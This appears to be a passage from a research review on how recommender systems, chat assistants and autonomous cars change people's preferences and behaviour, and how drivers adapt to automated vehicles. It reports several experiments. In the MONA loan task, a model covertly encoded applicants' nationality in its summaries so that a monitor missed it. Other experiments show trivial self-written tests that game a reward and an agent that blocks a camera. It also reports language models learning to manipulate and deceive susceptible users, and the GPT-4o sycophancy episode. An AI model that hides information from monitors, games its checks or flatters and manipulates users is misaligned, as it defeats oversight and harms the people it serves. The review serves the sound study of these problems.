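An invented case shows the effect of *a*. A user has position *y* between two news channels, one at −1 and the other at +1. Once the algorithm has estimated *y* correctly, its average recommendation is tanh(*ay*), an S-shaped function of *y* with values between −1 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, a user at 0.1 gets an average recommendation of 0.05 and drifts back toward the middle. If *a* is 2, the same user gets an average of about 0.2, moves outward, gets a more extreme average in response, and ends up near 0.96. A user who starts at −0.1 ends up near −0.96. The algorithm is designed only to give each user what they like, but it drives two people with almost identical views to opposite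 positions.

Lankireddy and colleagues prove that below a certain value of *a* (1 for the two channels), everyone reaches the same stopping point wherever they start. They also state that every stopping point is stable, meaning that nearby users return to it. The two channels are a counterexample, because when *a* is 2, the exact middle is a stopping point that nearby users move away from. The finding about exploitation doesn't depend on the stability claim.

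Their own simulation had three items and three users with different starting preferences. All three users ended at the same point when *a* was 7 and at different points when it was 8. Varying how fast users changed relative to the algorithm altered their paths but not the set of possible end points.

An operator might not notice any of this. The estimate converges on the user's actual preferences, so the algorithm's predictions become as accurate as the noise in the responses allows. To the operator, the recommender seems to have learned what the user always liked.

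With several users, one person's behaviour can also affect another's tastes. The algorithm identifies users by their attributes, and in one simulation a third user had nearly the same attributes as the first. When the third user accounted for only 2% of visits, the algorithm had too little data to tell the two apart, so it treated them alike and their tastes became similar. When the third user made 49% of visits, it learned the difference and their tastes diverged.

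These results come from a mathematical model in which every recommendation attracts the user and none repels them, whereas real people sometimes get sick of what a feed keeps offering. The model still shows that a system can influence people without a long horizon or a changing-response model. The influence is a side effect of learning from people while changing them. Carroll and colleagues' approach could in principle detect such a change, because it forecasts where users' preferences will end up, whatever the cause.

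The model also creates a problem for their baseline. When *a* is zero, the bandit recommends every item equally often, and all users drift to the average of the catalogue, whatever they liked at first. This bandit is close to the random recommender that stands in for natural change. If most of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, random lists will be mostly gossip, and the "natural" user may learn to like it. Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as an approximation that at least removes the recommender's own choices, but the feed still depends on the choices of whoever filled the catalogue.

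### Changes that users would welcome

A penalty on unfamiliar changes will also discourage good ones. A listener who discovers jazz through a music service has moved away from their initial preferences and, probably, from the preferences they would have developed by listening to random songs. The penalty would apply to this change much as it would to a growing preference for outrage.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach is conservative and will penalise some harmless recommenders. They don't want to penalise every departure from people's initial preferences, because that would encourage a system to keep tastes fixed. Instead, they combine several imperfect standards and treat a large distance from them as a reason to look more closely. During training, though, nobody investigates these cases, and the recommender learns to avoid whatever the formula penalises.

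*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting changes in preference instead of penalising them. It would cap how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline over a given period, and how far it may move them in any single step. The listener could come to love jazz over a year, but no feed could remake their taste in a week. Changes within those limits carry no penalty. The paper lets the baseline depend on cultural and developmental context, so a designer still has to choose one, and it doesn't have to be a random feed. Where preferences are hidden, the paper proposes comparing what people would choose in the same fixed situation. To approximate this, a platform could give two groups of users different recommenders for some months and then show both groups the same list.

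A penalty or a limit on changes in preference treats welcome and unwelcome changes of the same size alike. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues warn against calling every significant change in preference manipulation, and note that deciding whether a change harmed someone involves a dispute about values. They suggest that a platform could ask its users, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and have the recommender take the answer into account. The system would then have a target chosen by the user, provided that months of recommendations hadn't already changed the answer.

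## The case for keeping the system short-sighted on purpose

Penalising changes in preference requires a standard for how people ought to have developed. A fourth group of researchers would avoid that judgement by building a system that isn't rewarded for a person's later state. If making drivers more aggressive or readers more excitable never raises the system's score, training gives it no incentive to do so. On this view, ignoring lasting effects is a safeguard in a planner, though it looked like a fault earlier.

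The argument is most persuasive where nobody can say what the right outcome would be. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues point out that it would be hard to specify which preferences users should have. They add that ranking people's political views in code might be unethical. Designers don't need such a ranking if the system has no incentive to influence users' preferences. They also don't have to recognise every form of manipulation, which matters if the system could find methods they never thought of.

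Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences also leaves people free to change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that lacking this incentive is different from having an incentive to preserve preferences. A system that lacks the incentive won't resist a change that comes from a good argument. It also loses nothing when a listener discovers jazz, whereas a penalty for changes in preferences would count against that discovery.

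### Limiting how far ahead the system counts

A designer can set a learning system's discount factor to zero, so that only the reward for the present action counts. A less drastic option is to count rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignore later ones. Ordinary discounting gives distant rewards less weight but never quite ignores them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, while a ten-step cutoff would exclude it.

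A short horizon works against slow influence in two ways, as Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. During training, a system can't carry out a strategy that takes more steps than its horizon. Even if it can change someone quickly, the benefit may arrive too late to count. In one of their examples, an assistant can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy theory, which gives the assistant a reward of −100, but he likes the later ones, which give 100 each. The gains outweigh the initial loss only if the assistant's horizon is at least three steps.

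Suppose a person can change only once and never changes back. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then every sufficiently long planning horizon provably favours causing the change. This supports keeping the horizon short, but the result doesn't cover changes that raise reward immediately.

The clickbait discussed earlier is a change of that sort, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues warn that a platform that lengthens the horizon to prevent clickbait might then reward the recommender for making users addicted, an effect that takes many steps to develop. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

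### Cutting the path through a person's preferences

A designer can make a system ignore one way of affecting the future instead of the whole future. Farquhar and colleagues' 2022 method starts by marking part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. For a recommender, users' preferences might be delicate, but their loyalty to the service would not be, because a platform may fairly try to earn it with good recommendations.

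A recommendation can then lead to later clicks along two causal paths:

- recommendation → loyalty → clicks;
- recommendation → preferences → clicks.

An ordinary system gets credit for both. A *path-specific objective* gives it credit only for the first. If *a* is the recommendation, *S* the user's loyalty and *Z* the user's preferences, the two objectives are:

- ordinary: *R*(*a*, *S*(*a*), *Z*(*a*));
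- path-specific: *R*(*a*, *S*(*a*), *Z*(*ā*)).

Here *ā* is a default action, such as a random recommendation. The system still gets more reward if its choice makes the user more loyal, but the formula always uses the preferences the user would have had under the default. When the system acts over several steps, the designer also has to remove the arrow from loyalty to preferences, because otherwise the system could gain by changing preferences through loyalty.

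In the earlier example of browsers and fans, a browser clicks on 5 items in a mixed feed and 4 in an outrage feed. Suppose the default is the mixed feed. Showing outrage once then scores 4, and the following nine sessions score 5 each, because the formula still uses a browser's click rates. The total is 49, compared with 50 for showing the mixed feed every time. Showing outrage once scores one click lower however many sessions the system plans for, whereas the penalty in the previous section stopped working at 17 sessions. If the user becomes a fan for some other reason, the system can respond by showing what fans like.

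Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this flexibility with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still there, which makes it worthless, so it goes the long way. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They consider this responsiveness useful in many cases, though here it lets the agent benefit from knocking someone into a river.

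The difficult part is finding *Z*(*ā*), the preferences the user would have had. Designers can simulate a default policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences drift, or freeze preferences at their present value. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine these preferences, because nobody can observe a user who received a recommendation and yet kept, step after step, the preferences they would have had without it. The method avoids judging preferences, but designers still have to separate them from everything else about a person and predict them.

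### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

A system that counts only its next reward might seem unable to do anything that takes planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose putting the foresight into the reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later on, and the system maximises

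reward now + overseer's approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the current reward plus the rewards that actually follow. An ordinary system and a MONA system can both learn actions that bring benefits later, but the MONA system learns them only if the overseer can see why those benefits would follow.

A hypothetical tutoring program can give a pupil the answer, which the pupil rates at 5, or a hint, which the pupil rates at 3. A purely short-sighted tutor gives the answer every time. If a teacher adds 4 points of approval for the hint, the hint scores 7 and the tutor offers it. The tutor has no incentive to make the pupil dependent on it to get better ratings next month, because those ratings don't count toward its present score.

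Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to show that a MONA system has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The system can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present action.

The experiments tested the method on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. None measured a change in a person, but in each one an early action could distort a later evaluation, much as changing a user alters their later clicks.

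In the clearest experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time, so a model could score better by conveying nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor would miss.

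Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. One Welsh teacher, whom the model would score higher for accepting because of nationality, earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. The summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without nationality, and changing the label did not affect its decisions. These results held across five training runs.

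The monitor may not have caused the ordinary model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, but the model still encoded it covertly. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In another experiment, Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

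The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first box, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to block it, while an agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval feedback pushed in only one box. With more errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. At some intermediate horizons, it still got good results without blocking the camera.

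The safeguard fails if approval depends on what an action leads to. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The model in training soon learned to slip nationality into the summary again. For a recommender, the overseer therefore couldn't base approval on how long each user stayed, and would have to judge whether a recommendation seemed good for the user without seeing the outcome.

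The overseer also has to be able to judge a whole step. A teacher can do this when a step is one reply, but if a step is a month of messages, the system could change a pupil considerably within it, and MONA would not protect against that.

### How long-term incentives can return during training

The training procedure around a short-sighted learner may still reward long-term effects. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually adopts it. A short-sighted algorithm may only hide an incentive that is still present, and a change elsewhere in training can then reveal it.

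One test uses a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 now but adds 1 to its next reward. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of zero should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes one step later and future rewards have no weight.

A basic learning algorithm defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning systems that trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner remained short-sighted, but many populations now learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when it was time to copy, so selection spread a behaviour that the learners' own training discouraged. The effect was stronger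 in large populations and with frequent copying.

The effect appeared even when copying happened after every step, which a longer timescale can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so it is already receiving the benefit when selection happens.

A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the discount factor was again zero and there was no population. A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which is worth −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which is worth 0. It can then estimate that cooperation is as good as defection. Setting the discount factor to zero is therefore not always enough to make a system short-sighted.

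The same team simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further. When the researchers compared equally accurate recommenders, the extra drift appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems could pass a safety test that stronger ones would fail.

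One remedy tested was *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner between copies of the environment, so the reward for any investment it makes goes to a different learner. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

Companies may create the same kind of selection without using this algorithm. If a platform ran several short-sighted recommenders and kept the one with the best user retention after three months, it would favour any that happened to change users in profitable ways.

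### Retraining on long-term results

Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that it is often not obvious whether a system is truly myopic. Suppose a single recommender chooses one feed at a time and never compares sequences of feeds, but scores each choice by the clicks it predicts over the user's next ten sessions. Its designers might call it short-sighted, but if they keep retraining it on new data, it can end up with the same strategy as a system that plans.

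Suppose that one session of outrage turns a casual user into a curious one, and another turns a curious user into a fan. Casual and curious users click on 5 items in a mixed feed and 4 in an outrage feed. Fans click on 8 items in an outrage feed. The original recommender counts only immediate clicks, so it shows outrage to fans and the mixed feed to everyone else, apart from a few random trials. The table gives the ten-session totals that an accurate predictor would learn from the data after each round:

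| Data from | Casual user, mixed feed | Casual user, outrage | Curious user, mixed feed | Curious user, outrage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The original recommender | 50 | 49 | 50 | 76 |
| The first retrained version | 50 | 72 | 73 | 76 |

In the original data, showing outrage to a casual user looks like a small loss. The user becomes curious and then gets the mixed feed, for a total of 4 + 9 × 5 = 49 clicks. Showing outrage to a curious user looks excellent, because the user becomes a fan and clicks on 8 items in each of the other nine sessions. The first retrained version therefore shows outrage to curious users but not to casual ones.

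As a result, when a random trial shows outrage to a casual user, the user becomes curious, the new recommender shows more outrage, and the user becomes a fan. The total is now 4 + 4 + 8 × 8 = 72, so the second retrained version shows outrage to everyone. It has learned a two-stage strategy for turning casual users into fans, although each version only picked the feed with the highest predicted total.

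If the score is a discounted sum of all future clicks instead of a ten-session total, this procedure is *policy iteration*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It estimates the long-term value of each action under the current policy, switches to the highest-valued action in each situation, and repeats. With accurate estimates and a finite number of situations and actions, it reaches the best long-term policy.

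The equivalence depends on several assumptions:

- the score measures results over a long period;
- the data show which state each user is in, here casual, curious or fan;
- the recommender tries every kind of item on every kind of user often enough;
- the predictor is accurate, and the company retrains it on data from the latest version.

Real platforms meet these conditions only in part. Retraining does not make a recommender far-sighted if it is trained only on the next click, because later clicks are never counted toward an item in its data. A company that needs 60 days to measure long-term results, as in the Spotify work, can complete only about six clean rounds a year, while its catalogue and users change for other reasons. Companies also tend to mix data from several versions of the system. Mladenov and colleagues found that the effect of one recommendation may be too small to distinguish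 from noise.

These obstacles make the full strategy hard to learn, but the incentive remains. In the example, the first round already showed that outrage works on curious users. With more data or a better predictor, the system could learn the rest of the strategy even if nobody decided to lengthen its horizon. A platform that relies on short-sightedness therefore has to check not only the discount factor but also what behavior its training data and its selection of new versions reward.

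### Influence without an incentive

Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't remove side effects, so it can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues found this in 2022 when they tried path-specific objectives in Krueger's news simulation, using ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, and training time rose by less than 15%. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing users the same topics. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

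Short-sightedness can even make a side effect worse. In the earlier example of ten encounters, the far-sighted planner was less likely to leave the driver hostile than the planners that pushed in from the start, because keeping the driver cooperative for a while served its own objective.

Chat assistants raise a different problem called *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they would like to hear. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve it. When people reward agreeable answers immediately, even a system that plans no further than its current reply has an incentive to agree.

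*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real people.

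On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it said the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

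OpenAI released the update after offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it doesn't show whether the flattery changed anyone for longer than a conversation. But OpenAI concluded that its training had given too little weight to what happens later, which complicates the argument that giving it less weight is safer.

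Researchers disagree about the remedy. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing human raters a simulation of what an assistant's advice would lead to before they rate it. A rater who sees a purchase turn out badly has less reason to reward the cheerful reply that recommended it. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback depends on outcomes, as the frozen model's decisions did in the loan experiment, so it could bring back multi-step manipulation. They would keep the training short-sighted and improve the overseer's judgement of each reply.

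### Teaching, habits and other help that takes time

Keeping a system short-sighted also means giving up some of the most useful things it could do for people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) name educational assistants and therapy chatbots as products whose main purpose may be to change people for the better. Teaching a difficult concept can take many steps, and a system whose horizon is shorter than that can't learn how to teach it from the results.

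One example is an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired user to exercise. The user doesn't welcome the nudge at first but has more energy later. The trainer leaves the user alone if it plans only one or two time steps ahead, but nudges if it plans three or more. Mathematically, this resembles the assistant that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because in both cases an unwelcome action now makes the person value such actions more later. Limiting the planning horizon doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so a designer who does this to prevent the conspiracy theories also prevents the nudges to exercise.

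A path-specific objective has a similar drawback when the delicate part of a person is the part that needs to change. A recommender could still help users find good novels, but it would not be rewarded for helping them learn to enjoy difficult ones. The designer could leave literary taste out of the delicate part, but would then have to decide which changes in taste the system may pursue, a decision that removing the incentive was supposed to make unnecessary.

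MONA recovers some of this help, because an overseer can approve of a hint, a difficult exercise or an early night. How much it recovers depends on the overseer's foresight. In the tutoring example, if the teacher adds only 1 point for a hint, the hint scores 4 and the tutor goes back to giving the answer, which scores 5. A program trained with MONA would also not learn a useful way of teaching if no teacher would recognise it as useful. Farquhar and colleagues compare this loss to a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained to make only moves that people approved of would probably never have played it.

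They accept this cost for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. The exception was cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable and the developer did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

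## Do drivers change when they meet the same machine again?

The four approaches disagree partly about how much drivers change over repeated encounters. A fixed-response model is good enough if they hardly change, but not otherwise. Two experiments tested this directly by having the same people meet the same simulated car many times. Studies on real roads are closer to everyday driving, but they mostly compare how people treat automated and human-driven cars at one point in time.

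### Thirty-six encounters with one planner

In the 36-encounter experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, 10 people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of how each encounter began and then chose what to do from a menu. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The car used the leader–follower planner to slow them down.

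Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (*Z* = −5.798, *p* < .001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout (*Z* = −1.155, *p* = .248). People had rarely yielded at the roundabout from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car's influence there could not fall much.

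For in-person drivers, lane progress (how far along the road they got) rose on the highway (*t*(9) = −2.4), at the intersection (*t*(9) = −3.1) and at the roundabout (*t*(9) = −5.6). A combined test gave *t*(29) = −5.952, but it counts each of the ten drivers three times, so the separate tests are more reliable.

Drivers might get further because they have learned to handle the simulator, so the in-person participants first practised without autonomous cars until they reached expert-level scores. Online participants did no steering, so better steering can't explain why they changed. But practising without the autonomous car doesn't teach anyone how to get past one. The experiment can't separate learning what this particular car does from getting better at passing cars in general, because nobody met a different car for comparison.

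The roundabout produced no significant change online but the largest *t* value in person. Lane progress can rise because a driver stops yielding or because a driver who never yielded goes round faster. If the in-person drivers rarely yielded there either, their improvement looks more like skill or confidence than a decline in the car's influence.

The later driving study partly fills this gap. The same people learned to get around the leader–follower car but not the full planner's car, whereas a general gain in skill would probably have helped them with both. The highway and intersection results are therefore fairly good evidence that people in a simulator change how they respond to a car within a dozen encounters.

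### A one-lane bridge and a car that retaliates

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, studied what people do once they discover that a car will always give way. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, played 20 rounds of a game in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts nearer the bridge has the right of way, and the human started nearer in half the rounds. Each round paid $0.13, minus $0.01 for every two seconds the participant took to cross.

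Eighteen people met a cautious car that started to cross the bridge when it had the right of way, but reversed off the bridge if the human drove on. The researchers counted two behaviours as bullying: making the car reverse and finish second although it had the right of way, or blocking it until the round ended after 26 seconds.

The other 37 met a car that was equally cautious until someone bullied it. It then punished that person in the next round and cooperated again once they respected the right of way. Game theorists have long known that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but a car has to punish safely and without losing too much time itself.

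Cooper and colleagues' solution is a *Stackelberg punishment*: the policy that is best for the leader among those that keep the follower's payoff at or below a chosen cap. In symbols, the car chooses π to maximise

*V*_car(π, *M*(π)), subject to *V*_human(π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the car's policy, *M*(π) is the human's best response to it, each *V* is an expected payoff, and θ is the cap. With no cap, this is the ordinary leader–follower solution, and in this game the car always crosses first. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but then the car would never get across either. The experiment set θ at $0.02. The car drove to the bridge, blocked it for 18 seconds and then finished crossing.

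The results were:

| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied it only once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied it more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Everyone who bullied the cautious car did it again, while 14 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car stopped after one punishment. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .0016). Most of the others facing the punishing car stopped after a few rounds.

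The payoffs make this unsurprising. The solution to the game suggests that the human earns about 12 cents when the car yields and 10 when the car crosses first at normal speed, so bullying gains about 2 cents. But the next round then pays the human at most 2 cents instead of about 11, a loss of around 9.

The two groups learned opposite lessons. People usually needed a few rounds to learn that the cautious car would reverse, and then tended to exploit it at every opportunity. Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment in their 2025 paper as evidence that robots quickly lose influence over people. The cautious car did lose influence, but the punishing car gained it, with a rule that used only the previous round and did not estimate how a particular person was changing. Its designers still had to expect people to learn from it, and a fixed-response model leaves out that learning.

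The fairness ratings suggest that people changed how they responded to the car without changing their idea of what was fair. Most of those who met the cautious car admitted that their driving was unfair. The higher figure for the other group may mean only that they had driven more fairly. The ratings should be treated with some caution, because neither 32% nor 91% corresponds to a whole number of people in a group of 18, so the survey may have covered slightly different participants.

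The horn is a bigger problem, because the punishing car honked both while someone was bullying it and throughout the punishing round. Cooper and colleagues noticed informally that without the honking, people didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. The horn may have helped people understand the punishment, or it may have embarrassed or annoyed them into stopping. Survey answers suggested that the lost time was the main reason, but people aren't always good judges of why they changed. Testing a silent punishing car and a cautious car that honks would separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment.

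Nobody risked injury in either experiment, so someone who forces their way across a simulated bridge for 2 cents might never do so on a real one.

### How drivers treat automated cars on the road

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a road test in the Netherlands that separated how an automated car drives from what people expect of it. Every run used the same Toyota Prius and professional driver. On some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

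Eighteen men took part in their own cars. For safety reasons, nobody actually pulled out in front of the Prius. Instead, each man lowered a hand at the last moment he would still have done so as it approached. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the Prius looked self-driving (*p* = .001), although it drove the same way.

Participants then followed the Prius for about a kilometre, and their following distance didn't depend on how it looked (*p* = .722). The paper suggests this is because a driver who pulls out in front of a car can rely on that car to keep a safe distance, while a driver who follows must keep that distance himself. But the GPS sensors were accurate only to about 4 metres, which could have hidden a difference. Other field studies, reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), mostly found that people follow automated cars more closely than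 human-driven ones.

In the Dutch test, some drivers slowed down behind the Prius before overtaking it. These drivers left a shorter gap when they pulled back in as they encountered the self-driving version more times (*r* = −0.509, *p* = .005). Drivers who overtook without slowing down first showed no such trend (*p* = .728).

This is only weak evidence that repetition changes drivers. The correlation includes several runs by the same people, and each participant encountered the self-driving version at most six times. Before the last three encounters, participants also read either a reassuring or a worrying description of the car. The reassuring description made them accept smaller gaps (*p* = .042), so it may account for part of the trend. Soni and colleagues call for studies over longer periods.

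*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings of ordinary traffic made by Waymo's robotaxis. It compares 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven vehicles. A difference remained among cases with similar speeds. But gaps below 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%.

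One explanation Alhuraish and colleagues offer is that drivers exploit the Waymo's caution, but the data give this only limited support. In 91.4% of the cases, the gap between the Waymo and the car that cut in was steady or growing, which made a short gap less dangerous. They also acknowledge that the Waymo tends to leave more room ahead of it, which may make cutting in easier.

The exact distances are also doubtful. The median *minimum* distance during the manoeuvre is 12.10 metres, larger than the median gap when the car entered the lane, which should be impossible by the paper's own definitions. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, too short to show whether the drivers had behaved differently a year earlier.

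Passengers have noticed the same kind of behaviour. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one described a robotaxi that was too cautious to compete for a lane while other drivers cut in. This is consistent with exploitation, but a passenger can't tell whether those drivers cut in on everyone.

### Recognising the car, and differences between drivers

How drivers respond seems to depend on whether they know a car is automated. The doctoral thesis *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), which includes the Dutch road test, also reports a simulator experiment on joining a main road. When drivers could recognise the automated cars, they accepted smaller gaps if the cars drove defensively and larger gaps if the cars drove less defensively. When drivers couldn't recognise them, the pattern reversed, and they tended to copy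 the way the cars drove.

A model that uses only the car's movements would therefore predict the wrong reaction in one of the two cases. Reddy simulated traffic in which 75% of cars were automated and drove less defensively. Adding drivers' adaptation to the simulation raised the predicted delay for vehicles on the side road by up to 75%. Reddy warns that drivers' long-term behaviour could be very different from what short experiments find.

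Averages can also hide opposite reactions among drivers. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants drove significantly differently among automated cars, but not all in the same way. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022), a web-based experiment with 36 people, aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to say they would behave aggressively towards an automated car than towards a human-driven one.

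These results describe how people drive near automated cars, but a habit formed there could also carry over to other traffic. The closest evidence concerns people who use automation themselves. In a simulator comparison, drivers followed the car ahead more closely after a period of automated driving than before it, which the researchers attributed to adaptation. This effect of riding in an automated car may not apply to people who only drive near one.

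### When traffic changes but drivers do not

A change in average behaviour doesn't prove that any driver now responds differently to the same situation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator with different shares of automated trucks. When the share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. The trucks seemed to have made people more careful.

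The drivers had in fact kept the same habits. They always left more room behind trucks than behind cars, and with more trucks on the road they spent 48% of their following time behind one, up from 8%. Suppose a driver follows too closely 30.6% of the time behind a car and 4.6% of the time behind a truck. The change in the mix of vehicles is then enough to produce the whole fall:

- at the lower share of trucks: 0.92 × 30.6 + 0.08 × 4.6 ≈ 28.5%
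- at the higher share: 0.52 × 30.6 + 0.48 × 4.6 ≈ 18.1%

For these drivers, a fixed-response model would have worked, as long as it distinguished trucks from cars. But each person drove for only about half an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about how drivers adapt over months. Chen and colleagues' analysis accounted for the order of the drives, because people may speed up and follow more closely as they get used to a simulator. The same effect could have contributed to the increase in lane progress in the 36-encounter study.

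The finding matters for measuring how drivers change as robotaxi fleets grow, because cut-ins can become more frequent in a city for several reasons. Drivers may have become bolder, the robotaxis may have moved into districts where people already drove that way, or there may be more robotaxis to cut in front of.

### Meeting the same software in a different car

In the experiments, each person met the same car repeatedly. On real roads, drivers usually meet different cars from the same fleet, and they can learn from these encounters only if the cars are recognisable and drive alike. Suppose a commuter has 20 close interactions with other vehicles a day. Meeting a fleet's cars 36 times would take 180 days if the fleet made up 1% of traffic, or 18 days if it made up 10%.

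A larger fleet gives drivers more practice with the cars and less time to forget between encounters. A software update can change overnight how every car in the fleet drives, without changing how the cars look. Drivers would then apply what they had learned to cars that now behave differently.

People can also adapt to a fleet they have never encountered. In the Dutch test, a few reassuring sentences were enough to make drivers accept smaller gaps. News reports or a friend's story about robotaxis that always stop could have a similar effect, so even a driver's first encounter may depend on how the fleet behaved around other people.

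Punishment is harder for a fleet than for a single car, because the fleet has to recognise a driver who bullied another of its cars. In the bridge game, a driver gains about 2 cents by bullying and loses about 9 when punished. Punishment would therefore deter a driver who cares only about money if the next car recognised them more than about 22% of the time (2/9). On a real road, that probability would be close to zero unless the cars shared a record of drivers, which would let a car punish a driver it had never met.

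### How to test whether drivers change

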